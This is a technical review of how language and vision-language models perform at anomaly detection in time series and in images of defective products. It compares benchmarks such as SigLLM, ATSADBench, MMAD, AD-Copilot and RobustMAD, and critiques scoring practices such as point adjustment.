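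The evidence that step-by-step reasoning hurts these models' anomaly detection is fairly strong. When Zhou and Yu added "Let's think step by step" to a prompt with shortened digits, Gemini's affinity F1 fell from 0.503 to 0.208 on range anomalies and from 0.406 to 0.191 on point anomalies. With a worked example in the prompt, however, reasoning raised Gemini's score on frequency plots from 0.285 to 0.439, so their statement that performance drops across all models and anomaly types is too broad. The models they tested predate the widespread use of models trained to reason at length before answering, so the result may not hold for current ones.

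Shortening the series usually helped. It raised Gemini's score on frequency anomalies from 0.337 to 0.536, but left GPT-4o-mini's score on point anomalies unchanged at 0.41. Adding noise, which made small random changes to the digits, lowered GPT-4o-mini's best score with digits on frequency anomalies only from 0.513 to 0.484. If the models relied on exact repetition, the noise should have ruined their performance on these anomalies.

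The arithmetic test is less convincing. The false rule was never to carry a digit when adding. It cut Gemini's accuracy on five-digit sums from 100% to 12% but hardly changed its anomaly scores. However, the claim is about trends, and every model scored below 0.16 on trend anomalies in digits even when the prompt taught correct addition, so worse arithmetic had little room to lower those scores.

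Language models probably do share the human difficulty in seeing slight changes of slope, although Zhou and Yu conclude that they do not. Zhou and Yu planted changes so slight that five volunteers found none of 20, although they found 17.2 of 20 obvious ones on average. The models scored about as well on the slight changes as on the obvious ones, which is the basis for Zhou and Yu's conclusion. However, 57.5% of the series with slight changes contain no anomaly, and no model scored above 0.580, which is about what they would have scored by always answering "no anomalies". The models missed the slight changes, as the volunteers did, and also missed most of the obvious ones.

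### Why a change of frequency is hard to read from digits

Suppose a sensor produces the values 0, 7, 10, 7, 0, −7, −10, −7 over and over. The signal then briefly runs twice as fast, producing 0, 10, 0, −10. Every value in the fast stretch also occurs in the normal signal, so only the spacing of the peaks is unusual. To find the anomaly, a reader has to locate successive peaks, count the steps between them and notice that the count has changed.

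Frequency anomalies are hard to detect for a language model that receives a thousand numbers as text. Each number takes up one or more tokens, the positions are implicit unless the prompt states them, and the model has to compare spacing rather than values. The spacing is visible in a plot, but the anomaly can be tiny. The frequency anomalies in Zhou and Yu's data last 16 steps on average, or 1.6% of the plot's width.

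The standard tool for the job is the Fourier transform, which expresses a signal as a sum of regular waves. For a signal of T values, the strength of the wave that completes k cycles over the whole series is

P_k = |Σₜ x_t · e^(−2πikt/T)|²,

where the sum runs over all T values. A computer does this in well under a second. A language model that reads digits would have to carry out something equivalent in its internal calculations, with every value contributing to every result.

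In *Structured Frequency-Domain Evidence for LLM-Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Seo, Son and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well language models identify frequencies in a signal. They asked models to give the frequency of a single wave, to give the frequencies in a mixture of waves, and to say whether the frequency changed within a stretch of signal. For the first two tasks, they counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true frequency.

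| Correct answers (%) | Values with positions | Values and plot | Seasonal pattern removed | Values and summary of whole series | Values and summary of each window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single wave | 24.5 | 23.5 | 14.5 | 95.5 | 52.0 |
| Mixture of waves | 24.7 | 18.1 | 34.6 | 91.9 | 43.0 |
| Change within the series | 11.5 | 80.5 | 88.0 | 8.5 | 90.5 |

Given only the values, the model identified the frequency of a plain wave correctly just a quarter of the time. A plot didn't improve this, but it made a change of frequency much easier for the model to detect. The model scored 95.5% with a summary of the whole series because that summary lists the strongest frequencies, and the model only had to copy the answer. The summary cannot show where a change happened, which explains the 8.5% in the last row.

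### Giving the model a spectrum

Seo and colleagues built on LLM-TSAD, a method that Park and colleagues published in 2025. LLM-TSAD writes the position next to each value, so that the model does not have to count. It also splits the signal into a repeating seasonal part, a trend and a remainder,

x_t = s_t + τ_t + r_t,

and gives the model x_t − s_t, the signal without its repeating part. If the wave is regular, little remains except the trend and the places where the pattern broke.

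Seo and colleagues add two kinds of frequency summary to this prompt. The global summary covers the whole series and contains its main period, its strongest frequencies, the ratio of slow to fast oscillations and a number called spectral entropy. The local summary divides the series into overlapping windows and gives the main frequency and the spectral entropy of each. Spectral entropy is

H = −(1/log K) Σ p_k log p_k,

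where p_k is the share of the signal's power at frequency k, and K is the number of frequencies. It is 0 if all the power sits at one frequency and 1 if it is evenly spread. A window in which a regular wave breaks up will therefore have a higher entropy than its neighbours.

The table gives ordinary F1 for four models on Zhou and Yu's data, averaged over the four kinds of anomaly. The prompts contained no worked examples. The last two columns give results for inputs that combine text with a plot.

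| | Digits only | Plot only | LLM-TSAD | LLM-TSAD with frequency summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.134 | 0.573 | 0.766 | 0.780 |
| GPT-4o | 0.178 | 0.420 | 0.700 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.255 | 0.467 | 0.676 | 0.737 |
| InternVL2 76B | 0.134 | 0.239 | 0.347 | 0.422 |

Always answering "no anomalies" would score 0.318, so prompts with digits only do worse than no detector. Most of the improvement comes from how LLM-TSAD prepares the data. The frequency summaries add almost nothing to the ordinary F1 of GPT-4o and Gemini, although they raise affinity F1 by five to ten points for all four models. The local summary alone lowered Gemini's F1 from 0.766 to 0.629, and the score recovered only when the prompt also included the global summary.

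Results by anomaly type are available for Qwen2.5-VL. With positions and a plot but no other preparation, its F1 on frequency anomalies was 0.240. Removing the seasonal pattern raised it to 0.340, and adding both summaries raised it to 0.409. Frequency anomalies remained by far the hardest type, even with a table of frequencies in the prompt. The summaries helped more with trends, where F1 rose from 0.715 to 0.867. On point anomalies, removing the seasonal pattern lowered F1 from 0.881 to 0.775, and adding the summaries reversed only about half of that drop.

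The improved prompts leave much of the detection to conventional signal processing. A short program without a language model could compare each window's main frequency with that of the whole series and flag the windows that differ. Seo and colleagues' main comparison on the planted anomalies includes only language models, so it does not show how much the model adds to the summaries it receives.

### SigLLM on NASA, Yahoo and NAB signals

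SigLLM, the 2024 system described earlier, either asks a model to find the anomalies or has it forecast the signal and scores the forecast error. Alnegheimish and colleagues tested it on 492 series in 11 datasets. Two contain NASA spacecraft telemetry, four come from Yahoo, and five come from NAB, a collection that includes server loads, road traffic and tweet counts. They counted an anomaly as found if an alarm overlapped any part of it.

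| Detector | Average F1 over 11 datasets |
|---|---|
| AER, a deep detector that combines forecasting and reconstruction | 0.753 |
| ARIMA, a classical statistical forecasting model | 0.582 |
| SigLLM forecasting with Mistral 7B, best settings for each dataset | 0.525 |
| Moving average | 0.458 |
| SigLLM forecasting with Mistral 7B, best single setting | 0.410 |
| SigLLM prompting with Mistral 7B | 0.223 |
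| SigLLM prompting with GPT-3.5 | 0.133 |

Asking the model for the anomalies failed mainly because of false alarms. Mistral's precision was 0.219, even after Alnegheimish and colleagues used the labels to tune how many repeated answers had to agree. Forecasting did much better. They report that it came close to ARIMA but trailed AER by 30%.

Their headline F1 of 0.525 is too favourable, however, because they tried 16 ways of combining the forecasts and computing the error, then kept whichever scored highest on each dataset's test labels. The best single setting averages 0.410, which is 46% below AER, 30% below ARIMA and below a simple moving average.

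Three of the four Yahoo datasets, which account for 300 of the 492 series, are synthetic, as is one of the NAB datasets. On the seven recorded datasets, SigLLM averages 0.544 with the best settings for each dataset, slightly more than ARIMA's 0.536, while AER averages 0.711. ARIMA's overall lead over SigLLM thus comes entirely from the synthetic datasets, where ARIMA averages 0.662 and SigLLM 0.492.

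Much of the gap between SigLLM's scores on synthetic and recorded signals comes from two of the Yahoo datasets, in which most anomalies last a single step. The best single setting smooths the forecast errors before looking for large ones, which flattens short spikes. It scores 0.008 and 0.016 on those two datasets but averages 0.493 on the seven recorded ones. SigLLM's weakness on synthetic signals is therefore due more to this smoothing step than to the language model.

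### Satellite telemetry in ATSADBench

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduced ATSADBench, a benchmark for detecting satellite faults. Its signals come from a simulator, so it falls between Zhou and Yu's planted anomalies and recorded faults. Each simulation runs normally for 1,500 seconds and then with a fault for 500 seconds. The fault affects either a gyroscope or a star sensor, which works out the satellite's orientation from the stars. The faulty instrument's output freezes, shifts by a constant amount or drifts gradually from the true value.

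Some tasks use a single signal and others use several. In those with several, the faulty sensor is either a spare, so nothing else changes, or part of the control loop, so the satellite reacts to the false readings and the fault spreads to other signals. Liu and colleagues tested two open models, DeepSeek-V3 (the March 2025 version) and Qwen3-235B, against three trained detectors.

| Average F1 | One signal | Several signals, spare sensor | Several signals, sensor in control loop | All tasks |
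|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, asked for anomalies | 0.493 | 0.452 | 0.463 | 0.469 |
| Qwen3, asked for anomalies | 0.485 | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.334 |
| TFMAE, trained | 0.528 | 0.684 | 0.509 | 0.574 |
| DeepSeek-V3, forecasting | 0.712 | 0.558 | 0.568 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3, forecasting | 0.710 | 0.420 | 0.470 | 0.533 |
| GCAD, trained, forecasting | 0.319 | 0.941 | 0.912 | 0.724 |

When asked for the anomalies directly, DeepSeek-V3 scored an F1 of 0.469, about 10 percentage points below TFMAE, the best trained detector of that type. But half of the test points are anomalous, so a program that flagged every point would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. On average, only GCAD beats that, and both DeepSeek-V3 and TFMAE do worse.

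On single signals, both language models scored 0.71 by forecasting, far above GCAD. With several signals, they fell to between 0.42 and 0.57, while GCAD rose above 0.9. Liu and colleagues found that the models often mistook normal fluctuations in one signal for anomalies. The prompts for several signals also gave the models little context. A model asked to find anomalies received ten readings at a time, or five seconds of data, compared with 500 readings for a single signal. If a sensor has been off by a constant amount for a minute, five seconds of its readings look normal unless the model notices that they disagree with the other signals.

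Liu and colleagues also tried adding four examples to the prompt, one normal and three with synthetic faults. They report that F1 rose by 11% for DeepSeek-V3 and 28% for Qwen3 when the models had to name the anomalies. But the models classified a slightly smaller share of windows correctly, and their alarms became much more continuous. This would be consistent with the examples mainly making the models raise more alarms, which raises F1 when half of the data is anomalous.

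The study includes one recorded fault, a gyroscope failure in July 2022 that ended in structural damage to a satellite. Alarms based on Qwen3's forecasts of the signals started promptly when the fault began, but there were also two false alarms in the 1,000 seconds before it. Adding a normal example to the prompt removed the false alarms and gave an F1 of 0.938, but retrieving a similar stretch of normal data produced a false alarm that lasted more than four minutes. One event isn't enough to establish how often either result would occur.

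### When the forecast is too good

In both SigLLM and ATSADBench, forecasting worked better than asking the model to identify the anomalies. Forecasting depends on the model predicting normal behaviour well and abnormal behaviour badly. *Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) argues that this becomes less reliable as models improve, because a powerful model may predict or reconstruct an anomaly as accurately as normal data.

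Their baseline results are consistent with the argument. They ran several forecasting and reconstruction models on recordings from servers, a pump and two water plants. One model, GPT4TS, adapts the language model GPT-2, and the others are built for time series. On SWaT, a dataset from a water treatment plant, every model had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.28, so an anomalous window usually had a smaller error than a normal one. AUROC was also below 0.5 for every model on the pump data. A fault that makes a signal flat or very regular could produce this result, because such a signal is easy to predict.

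Hermary and colleagues propose detecting anomalies without forecasting. They turn each time step into a single token, pass a window of tokens through an unmodified language model, and run an isolation forest on the model's internal representation. As a control, they also run the isolation forest on the raw signals and on the tokens before they enter the model. This helps show whether the isolation forest alone could produce a good score.

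### Point adjustment and other disputes about scoring

Many papers on time series use point adjustment, which credits a detector with catching every moment of an anomaly if it flags at least one. The rationale is that an engineer needs only one alarm to start investigating. But a detector can easily flag part of a long anomaly by chance.

A random detector flags each moment in a series with a probability of 5%, without looking at the data. If the series has 1,000 moments and a single anomaly that lasts 100 of them, the detector flags on average 5 anomalous moments and 45 normal ones. The probability that it flags at least one anomalous moment is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If it does, point adjustment counts all 100 anomalous moments as found. The table compares the random detector with a working one that finds 60 of them and raises 50 false alarms.

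| | True positives | False positives | False negatives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random detector | 5 | 45 | 95 | 0.07 |
| Working detector | 60 | 50 | 40 | 0.57 |
| Random detector, point-adjusted | 100 | 45 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Working detector, point-adjusted | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.80 |

After point adjustment, the random detector scores best. The effect grows with the length of the anomalies and disappears if each lasts only a single time point. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier warning by Kim and colleagues that point adjustment can inflate scores. A language model's unadjusted F1 is therefore not comparable with a trained detector's published F1 that includes the adjustment.

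The alternatives have weaknesses too. SigLLM's rule also accepts a partial overlap, but it counts alarms as intervals, so 45 scattered false alarms would greatly lower a random detector's precision. But a single alarm covering the whole series would count as a correct detection. An isolation forest that flagged everything scored 0.603 on affinity F1. Volume under the surface, which Paparrizos and colleagues proposed in 2022, needs a graded score for each moment. Zhou and Yu could not use it because their models return only intervals.

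The labels are also in dispute. Wu and Keogh argued in 2021 that popular benchmarks contain mislabelled anomalies and others so obvious that finding them proves little, and that much of the field's apparent progress may be an illusion. They criticised data from Yahoo, NASA and Numenta, the company behind NAB. SigLLM's datasets come from the same three sources. Zhou and Yu cite poor labels as one reason for generating their own data. Liu and Paparrizos responded in 2024 with TSB-AD, intended as a more reliable benchmark. Its part for single signals is called TSB-AD-U.

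### The same prompts on planted and recorded anomalies

Seo and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on both the planted anomalies and eight groups of signals from TSB-AD-U. Most of these groups contain recorded signals, so its results on planted anomalies and recorded signals can be compared fairly directly. The competing detectors are those that the earlier LLM-TSAD study found strongest in each of three families.

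| Eight groups from TSB-AD-U | F1 | Affinity F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-TSAD with frequency summaries | 0.403 | 0.804 |
| LLM-TSAD | 0.369 | 0.802 |
| SR, a method from Microsoft (2019) | 0.306 | 0.759 |
| Chronos, a forecasting model pretrained on time series | 0.251 | 0.759 |
| USAD, a deep detector | 0.245 | 0.552 |
| Zhou and Yu's prompting method | 0.068 | 0.310 |

Language models are poor at finding anomalies in unprepared data, whether the anomalies are planted or recorded. Zhou and Yu's prompting method came last in this comparison, digits alone did badly on planted anomalies, and direct questions did badly in SigLLM. Removing the seasonal pattern and stating the positions helps with both kinds of anomaly.

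The best methods score higher on synthetic anomalies than on recorded signals. With frequency summaries, Gemini's F1 on planted anomalies was 0.64 from text alone and 0.78 with a plot, but on TSB-AD-U it was 0.40. The summaries added 0.034 to F1 there and practically nothing to affinity F1. Clean waves with a single planted change are easy for methods that describe a signal by its main frequencies, but real signals often have several rhythms, gaps and drifts at once.

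The advantage of plots is also less certain outside Zhou and Yu's data. On the Yahoo signals, GPT-4o-mini's best affinity F1 was 0.722 with plots and 0.458 with text, but InternVL2 did better with text (0.555) than with plots (0.374). Most of the Yahoo signals are also synthetic, so this is at best a partial test on recorded data.

The results on TSB-AD-U are more favourable to language models than SigLLM's, where even a tuned forecast trailed ARIMA on average. The improvement is plausible because Gemini 2.5 Flash is a much stronger model than Mistral 7B and LLM-TSAD prepares the signal more carefully. But the comparison covers only part of the benchmark and omits both ARIMA and AER, the strongest detector in the SigLLM study. A lead of 0.10 in F1 over SR therefore does not show that a language model would beat ARIMA or AER on the same signals.

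## Question-and-answer benchmarks for images of defective products

Factories photograph products on the line and check the pictures for scratches, cracks, stains and missing parts. The standard datasets for this task supply each defective picture with a short label, such as "crack", and a mask that marks the defective pixels. These datasets contained no questions for a vision-language model to answer, so benchmark designers have added them, usually with another language model's help.

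### From defect masks to multiple-choice questions

*MMAD* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 images, which cover 38 kinds of product and 244 kinds of defect. The images come from four public datasets. MVTec AD is the best known, VisA contains more complex scenes such as circuit boards, GoodsAD contains supermarket goods, and MVTec LOCO AD includes logical defects such as a missing part.

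GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, first described each image. It might have missed the defects on its own, so the prompt highlighted them in red, gave their type and position, and included the most similar picture of a normal product. GPT-4V then turned each description into multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer. A team of 26 people checked the questions in just over 200 hours. If that is their combined time, they spent about 18 seconds on each question on average.

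The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Models that accept several images also received a random picture of a normal product for comparison.

| Question | Chance | Ordinary people | Experts | LLaVA-1.5 7B | InternVL2 76B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a defect? | 50.0 | 86.9 | 95.2 | 51.3 | 68.3 | 68.6 |
| What type of defect is it? | 25.0 | 66.3 | 75.0 | 37.0 | 54.2 | 65.8 |
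| Where is it? | 25.0 | 85.6 | 92.3 | 36.6 | 56.7 | 55.6 |
| What does it look like? | 25.0 | 71.3 | 83.3 | 50.6 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| What effect could it have? | 25.0 | 81.5 | 94.2 | 69.8 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| What is the product? | 25.0 | 89.6 | 86.1 | 68.3 | 86.4 | 95.0 |
| What are its parts and functions? | 25.0 | 69.7 | 80.4 | 69.5 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Average | 28.6 | 78.7 | 86.7 | 54.7 | 70.8 | 74.9 |

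GPT-4o's average score is four points below that of ordinary people, but detection counts for only one seventh of the average. On detection alone, GPT-4o is 18 points behind ordinary people and 27 behind the experts. The human scores are rough because they come from eight people and a sample of 177 questions. The three experts were researchers in anomaly detection, not factory inspectors.

A model can answer many of the other questions without finding a defect. Asking what type of defect a product has reveals that it has one. LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model from 2023, could barely tell defective products from normal ones, yet it correctly answered 70% of the questions about a defect's likely effects. General knowledge, such as knowing that a cracked bottle may leak, is probably enough to answer many of these.

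Written background knowledge has a similarly uneven effect. Jiang and colleagues gave four open models a description of each product's normal appearance and possible defects. Accuracy at identifying the type of defect rose by 17 to 20 points, but detection accuracy changed by between −1.6 and +5.6 points. A list of possible defects, like the named categories in *AD-LLM*, lets a model choose among known answers instead of solving an open problem.

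For detection, MMAD uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on normal and defective images, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Balanced accuracy matters because the mix of images can be very uneven. *MAU-GPT* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces another question-and-answer dataset, in which 80% of the images are normal. The paper's fine-tuned model averages 82.1% on yes-or-no questions. If that figure is plain accuracy and the test images have the same mix, always answering "normal" would score about 80%.

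### Why models miss small defects

In MMAD, the effect of a normal reference picture depended on the model, even for detection, where it should help most. When the prompt included the most similar normal picture, InternVL2 76B's detection accuracy rose from 64.3% to 69.2%, but LLaVA-NeXT 34B's fell from 60.3% to 56.8%. Adding more normal pictures helped InternVL2 little, and some of its scores fell with more than eight.

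In *AD-Copilot*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) suggest that general models miss small defects even with a reference picture partly because they compare the pictures too late. An image encoder first divides each picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers, called a visual token. If a token covers 28 by 28 pixels, a scratch two pixels wide that runs across it fills only about 7% of its area. The encoder also processes each picture separately, so it can't identify the details that differ and preserve them. The language model then compares the pictures using features that training has aligned with words. These features usually capture a hole, which is easy to describe, but may lose a faint scratch.

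The other explanation is that models learn mostly from general web pictures, which rarely show industrial parts, let alone labelled defects.

AD-Copilot, released in March 2026, addresses both problems. It adds a comparison encoder to Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open model. The encoder compares the features of each picture with those of the previous one and condenses the differences into 100 extra tokens. The training data contain more than 620,000 samples from 327 industrial categories, none of which occur in MMAD. Each sample pairs a picture with a normal one and describes how they differ. The final training stage uses reinforcement learning to reward correct choices and accurate boxes around defects, and the model learns to reason before it answers.

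| MMAD score (%) | Detection | Type of defect | Location | Description | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 71.1 | 56.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 72.7 | 62.3 | 67.2 | 73.6 | 77.0 |
| AD-Copilot, direct answers | 73.6 | 67.9 | 64.1 | 80.6 | 78.7 |
| AD-Copilot, with reasoning | 74.0 | 74.3 | 76.4 | 84.9 | 82.3 |
| Experts | 95.2 | 75.0 | 92.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 |

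AD-Copilot averaged 82.3%, higher than ordinary people. It scored 18 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL 7B at identifying the type of defect and 21 points higher on descriptions, but less than three points higher on detection. It still got about a quarter of the yes-or-no decisions wrong, while the experts got 5% wrong.

AD-Copilot also beats the experts at describing defects, but this may be partly because it learned how models like GPT-4V phrase a correct answer. GPT-4V wrote MMAD's answers, and two similar models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL 72B, wrote AD-Copilot's training texts.

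Most of the improvement comes from the training data. When Jiang and colleagues trained the same model without the comparison encoder, it averaged 80.5%, so training accounts for about eight of the ten points gained over Qwen2.5-VL 7B and the encoder for about two. The lack of industrial pictures therefore seems to be the larger problem, although a better comparison module might change that.

Another experiment shows that the average depends so little on detection that it can stay high when detection gets much worse. Without the reference picture, AD-Copilot's average fell only from 82.3% to 79.2%, but its F1 for detection fell from 0.742 to 0.364.

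Three competing models, AnomalyR1, OmniAD and EMIT, score between 77% and 82% on average, but their developers trained them on part of MMAD's test data, so their scores are not comparable with those of the other models.

### Drawing a box around the defect

MMAD tests location by offering phrases such as "upper left". MMAD-BBox, an extension from the AD-Copilot paper, uses the same images but asks for the coordinates of one or more boxes. The score is intersection over union (IoU),

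IoU = area of overlap / area covered by either region,

where one region consists of all the predicted boxes and the other of all the true ones. Merging the boxes avoids arguments over whether a broken line of scratches is one defect or five.

AD-Copilot answered 76.4% of the multiple-choice questions about location correctly, but its boxes reached an IoU of 0.5 in only 21.0% of cases, compared with 5.2% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The paper calls this a 3.35-fold improvement, but its figures imply a factor of about four. AD-Copilot had a mean IoU of 0.253, while the highest among the general models tested was 0.166, for ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL.

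IoU is a strict measure for small defects. A box of 20 by 20 pixels that is the right size but seven pixels too far right and seven too low has an IoU of only 0.27, although an inspector would still find the defect. But even when Jiang and colleagues required an IoU of only 0.1, AD-Copilot succeeded in 55% of cases, so choosing the right phrase from a list is much easier than finding the defect.

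Larger models do better, at least on familiar datasets. In *DifferAD-R1*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of pictures, one normal and one to inspect. Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters had a mean IoU of 0.424 on defective pictures from MVTec AD. Its mean IoU fell to 0.216 on AD-DualDiff, a new set of 13,003 pairs with more cluttered backgrounds and fainter defects.

The paper's own model, DifferAD-R1, scored 0.492 and 0.377, although it is built on a model with only seven billion parameters. Its reinforcement learning used 10,000 pairs of altered everyday photographs and phone covers with synthetic defects, but no real industrial defects. The reward gave partial credit to a box of roughly the right size near the defect, even if the two did not overlap. Without partial credit, a near miss would earn no more than a distant one, so the reward would not guide the model toward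 the defect.

This test can also make general models look better than they are. Its main measure counts a normal picture as correct if the model draws no box, and 26% of the pairs in AD-DualDiff contain no defect, so a model that never reported a defect would score 26%. Six of the 14 other models scored lower.

### Open-ended and misleading questions

*RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 4,510 multiple-choice questions and 7,380 open-ended ones, which are closer to an inspector's work because an inspector rarely has four answers to choose from. The questions cover 410 images from MVTec AD and VisA. GPT-5 drafted the questions and answers, and 12 experts spent about 560 hours checking them. The tests concentrated on models with about four billion parameters, which a factory can run on its own hardware.

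Some questions are about the product, some about defects in a single picture, and some about defects in a picture shown next to a normal one. Others have no proper answer, for example because they mention a part that is not in the picture. GPT-5 graded the open-ended replies from 1 to 5, using the checked answers as a reference. In a 5% sample, human judges agreed with 93.8% of its grades.

| | Multiple choice, all (%) | Defects, one picture (%) | Defects, with normal picture (%) | Unanswerable (%) | Open-ended, all (1–5) |
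|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 63.4 | 55.0 | 56.7 | 50.3 | 2.10 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 72.7 | 65.4 | 70.9 | 64.4 | 2.27 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.0 | 76.7 | 76.2 | 73.7 | 58.6 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 88.3 | 76.6 | 84.9 | 86.0 | 3.12 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.3 | 74.2 | 79.6 | 76.3 | 2.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.8 | 86.1 | 86.8 | 97.1 | 3.71 |

The question format can change which model looks better. GPT-5 Nano scored almost six points higher than MiniCPM-V 4.0 on multiple-choice questions but lower on open-ended ones. Arunan and colleagues also note that Qwen3-VL 4B answered 97.6% of the multiple-choice questions about products correctly but averaged less than 4 out of 5 on the open-ended ones. That comparison is weaker because the two scales measure different things. The judge of the open-ended answers also grades completeness and style, so a correct but brief reply can lose points. On unanswerable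 questions, a reply that only points out the mismatch gets a low grade, even though it avoids the dangerous mistake of inventing an answer.

Leading questions are a more serious risk. In one example, a model given a neutral question about a cable correctly reported exposed, frayed copper wires. When asked to confirm that the cable had no major defects, it replied that the insulation was intact. Arunan and colleagues do not report how often this happens, but a factory could easily write a leading question into its standard prompt.

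Accuracy also depends on the product. Qwen3-VL 4B answered 80% of the single-picture questions about defects correctly for ordinary objects, but only 61% for cables, transistors and circuit boards. Blurring or darkening the pictures lowered the small models' overall accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 points. This average understates some losses because it includes questions about the product, which remained easy. When GPT-5 Nano had a normal picture for comparison, blurring or darkening reduced its accuracy on defects from 79.6% to 73.1%.

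### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning at length before answering improves models' results on many tasks but mostly worsens them on defects. In the AD-Copilot study, turning on reasoning lowered detection accuracy from 65.3% to 55.9% for Seed1.5-VL and from 68.7% to 56.3% for Qwen3-VL 8B. Qwen3-VL's average over the seven kinds of question stayed almost the same because reasoning helped it describe defects.

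*M3-AD*, a benchmark and training method from March 2026, compares the two kinds of model on textures, industrial workpieces and electronic components. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | Textures | Workpieces | Electronics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B, direct answers | 83.1 | 69.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, reasoning | 68.0 | 55.9 | 48.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, direct answers | 70.5 | 63.2 | 57.3 | 63.7 |
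| Qwen3-VL 8B, reasoning | 86.0 | 56.7 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, direct answers | 87.3 | 73.8 | 77.5 | 79.5 |
| IAD-R1 7B, trained to reason about defects | 87.0 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| RA-Monitor 4B, trained to reflect | 91.1 | 72.9 | 77.1 | 80.4 |
| RA-Monitor 8B, trained to reflect | 88.2 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 80.1 |

On electronics, both general reasoning models did worse than a coin toss. Reasoning did help the 8B model on textures. Where it hurt, the cause may be that a model without a clear view of the defect reasons from what usually goes wrong with such a product. In an example from the AD-Copilot paper, GPT-5 assumed that a component's pins had been cut off, when the real defect was a splash of solder.

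Reasoning works better after training on defects. RA-Monitor, the method in *M3-AD*, trains Qwen3-VL to make a first judgement and revise it where necessary. The reinforcement learning reward is +1 when reflection corrects a wrong judgement, −1 when it overturns a correct one, and −0.5 when it changes nothing, to discourage pointless reflection.

Much of RA-Monitor's gain comes from training on defects in general. Before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning with ordinary reasoning raised the 8B model's score from 63.7% to 74.7%, and adding examples of reflection raised it to 78.3%. The fine-tuning and test images come from the same pool of public datasets, which may favour RA-Monitor over models without this training. Qwen3-VL 32B came within a point of RA-Monitor with no special training.

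These results may not hold for the strongest current models. The commercial models in *M3-AD* are small versions of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5, and the strongest one in RobustMAD is Gemini 3 Flash.

### Image detectors that do not answer questions

PatchCore, the best-known memory-bank detector, is essentially a nearest-neighbour detector for pieces of an image. It passes pictures of normal products through a pretrained image network and stores the features of many small patches. For a new picture, it measures how far each patch is from the most similar stored patch. These distances form a map of likely defects, and the most unusual patches determine the score for the whole picture.

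Wang and colleagues note in *DifferAD-R1* that detectors of this general kind often exceed an AUROC of 0.99 on MVTec AD, for both whole images and individual pixels. These detectors work in the one-class setting and need normal pictures of every product. When the product changes, the factory has to collect new pictures.

Detectors based on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, avoid this step. WinCLIP compares parts of a picture with written descriptions of normal and damaged objects. AnomalyCLIP learns descriptions that do not depend on the product. In a typical version, the probability that a patch is defective is

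p = e^(γ·cos(v, d)) / (e^(γ·cos(v, d)) + e^(γ·cos(v, n))),

where v is the patch's embedding, d and n are the embeddings for "defective" and "normal", and γ controls how sharply the score reacts to small differences. With γ = 20, a patch whose similarities to d and n are 0.30 and 0.25 gets a probability of 0.73.

These detectors' strong scores can't be compared directly with those of prompted models, because AUROC and the seven-part MMAD average measure different things. The MMAD average covers product knowledge as well as detection, and each answer is marked right or wrong. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks defective images above normal ones, so the user's choice of threshold doesn't affect it.

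MMAD's detection question allows a rough comparison. If the scores of normal and defective images follow two bell curves of equal width, the best balanced accuracy a detector can reach is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. An AUROC of 0.99 then corresponds to 95%, about the same as the human experts' score on MMAD. AnomalyCLIP's AUROC of 0.821 on VisA corresponds to 74%, about the same as AD-Copilot's. These figures assume the best possible threshold and come from different images, so small gaps between them mean nothing. They do suggest that memory-bank detectors with normal pictures of the product are far ahead of prompted models on the kind of defects in MVTec AD.

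Jiang and colleagues gave InternVL2 40B the anomaly maps produced by two detectors, PatchCore and AnomalyCLIP, and its detection accuracy on MMAD fell from 63.8% by between 4 and 13 points. One reason is that the maps also marked regions on normal products, which caused false alarms. Boxes drawn from the true masks raised accuracy by ten points, while a written statement of the defect's position and size raised it by 25. The model evidently has trouble interpreting marks on an image, even when they are correct.

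### One system measured both ways

*GenAU* (Zhou, Rehm and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that both scores images and answers questions about them. It adds two special tokens to a vision-language model, one for normal regions and one for defects. The model's internal representations of these tokens replace n and d in the formula above, which produces a map of the defect. The image score combines the map's highest value with the model's tendency to answer "normal" or "defect".

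In the July 2026 paper, GenAU is trained on labelled defects from MVTec AD and tested on other datasets. The paper calls this "zero-shot" because the products are new to the model, but the model has learned from real defects. The table gives AUROCs, and those for WinCLIP and AnomalyCLIP come from earlier papers.

| | VisA, images | VisA, pixels | MPDD, images | Real-IAD, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
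| WinCLIP | 0.781 | 0.796 | 0.636 | 0.750 |
| AnomalyCLIP | 0.821 | 0.955 | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| GenAU 7B | 0.876 | 0.947 | 0.703 | 0.847 |

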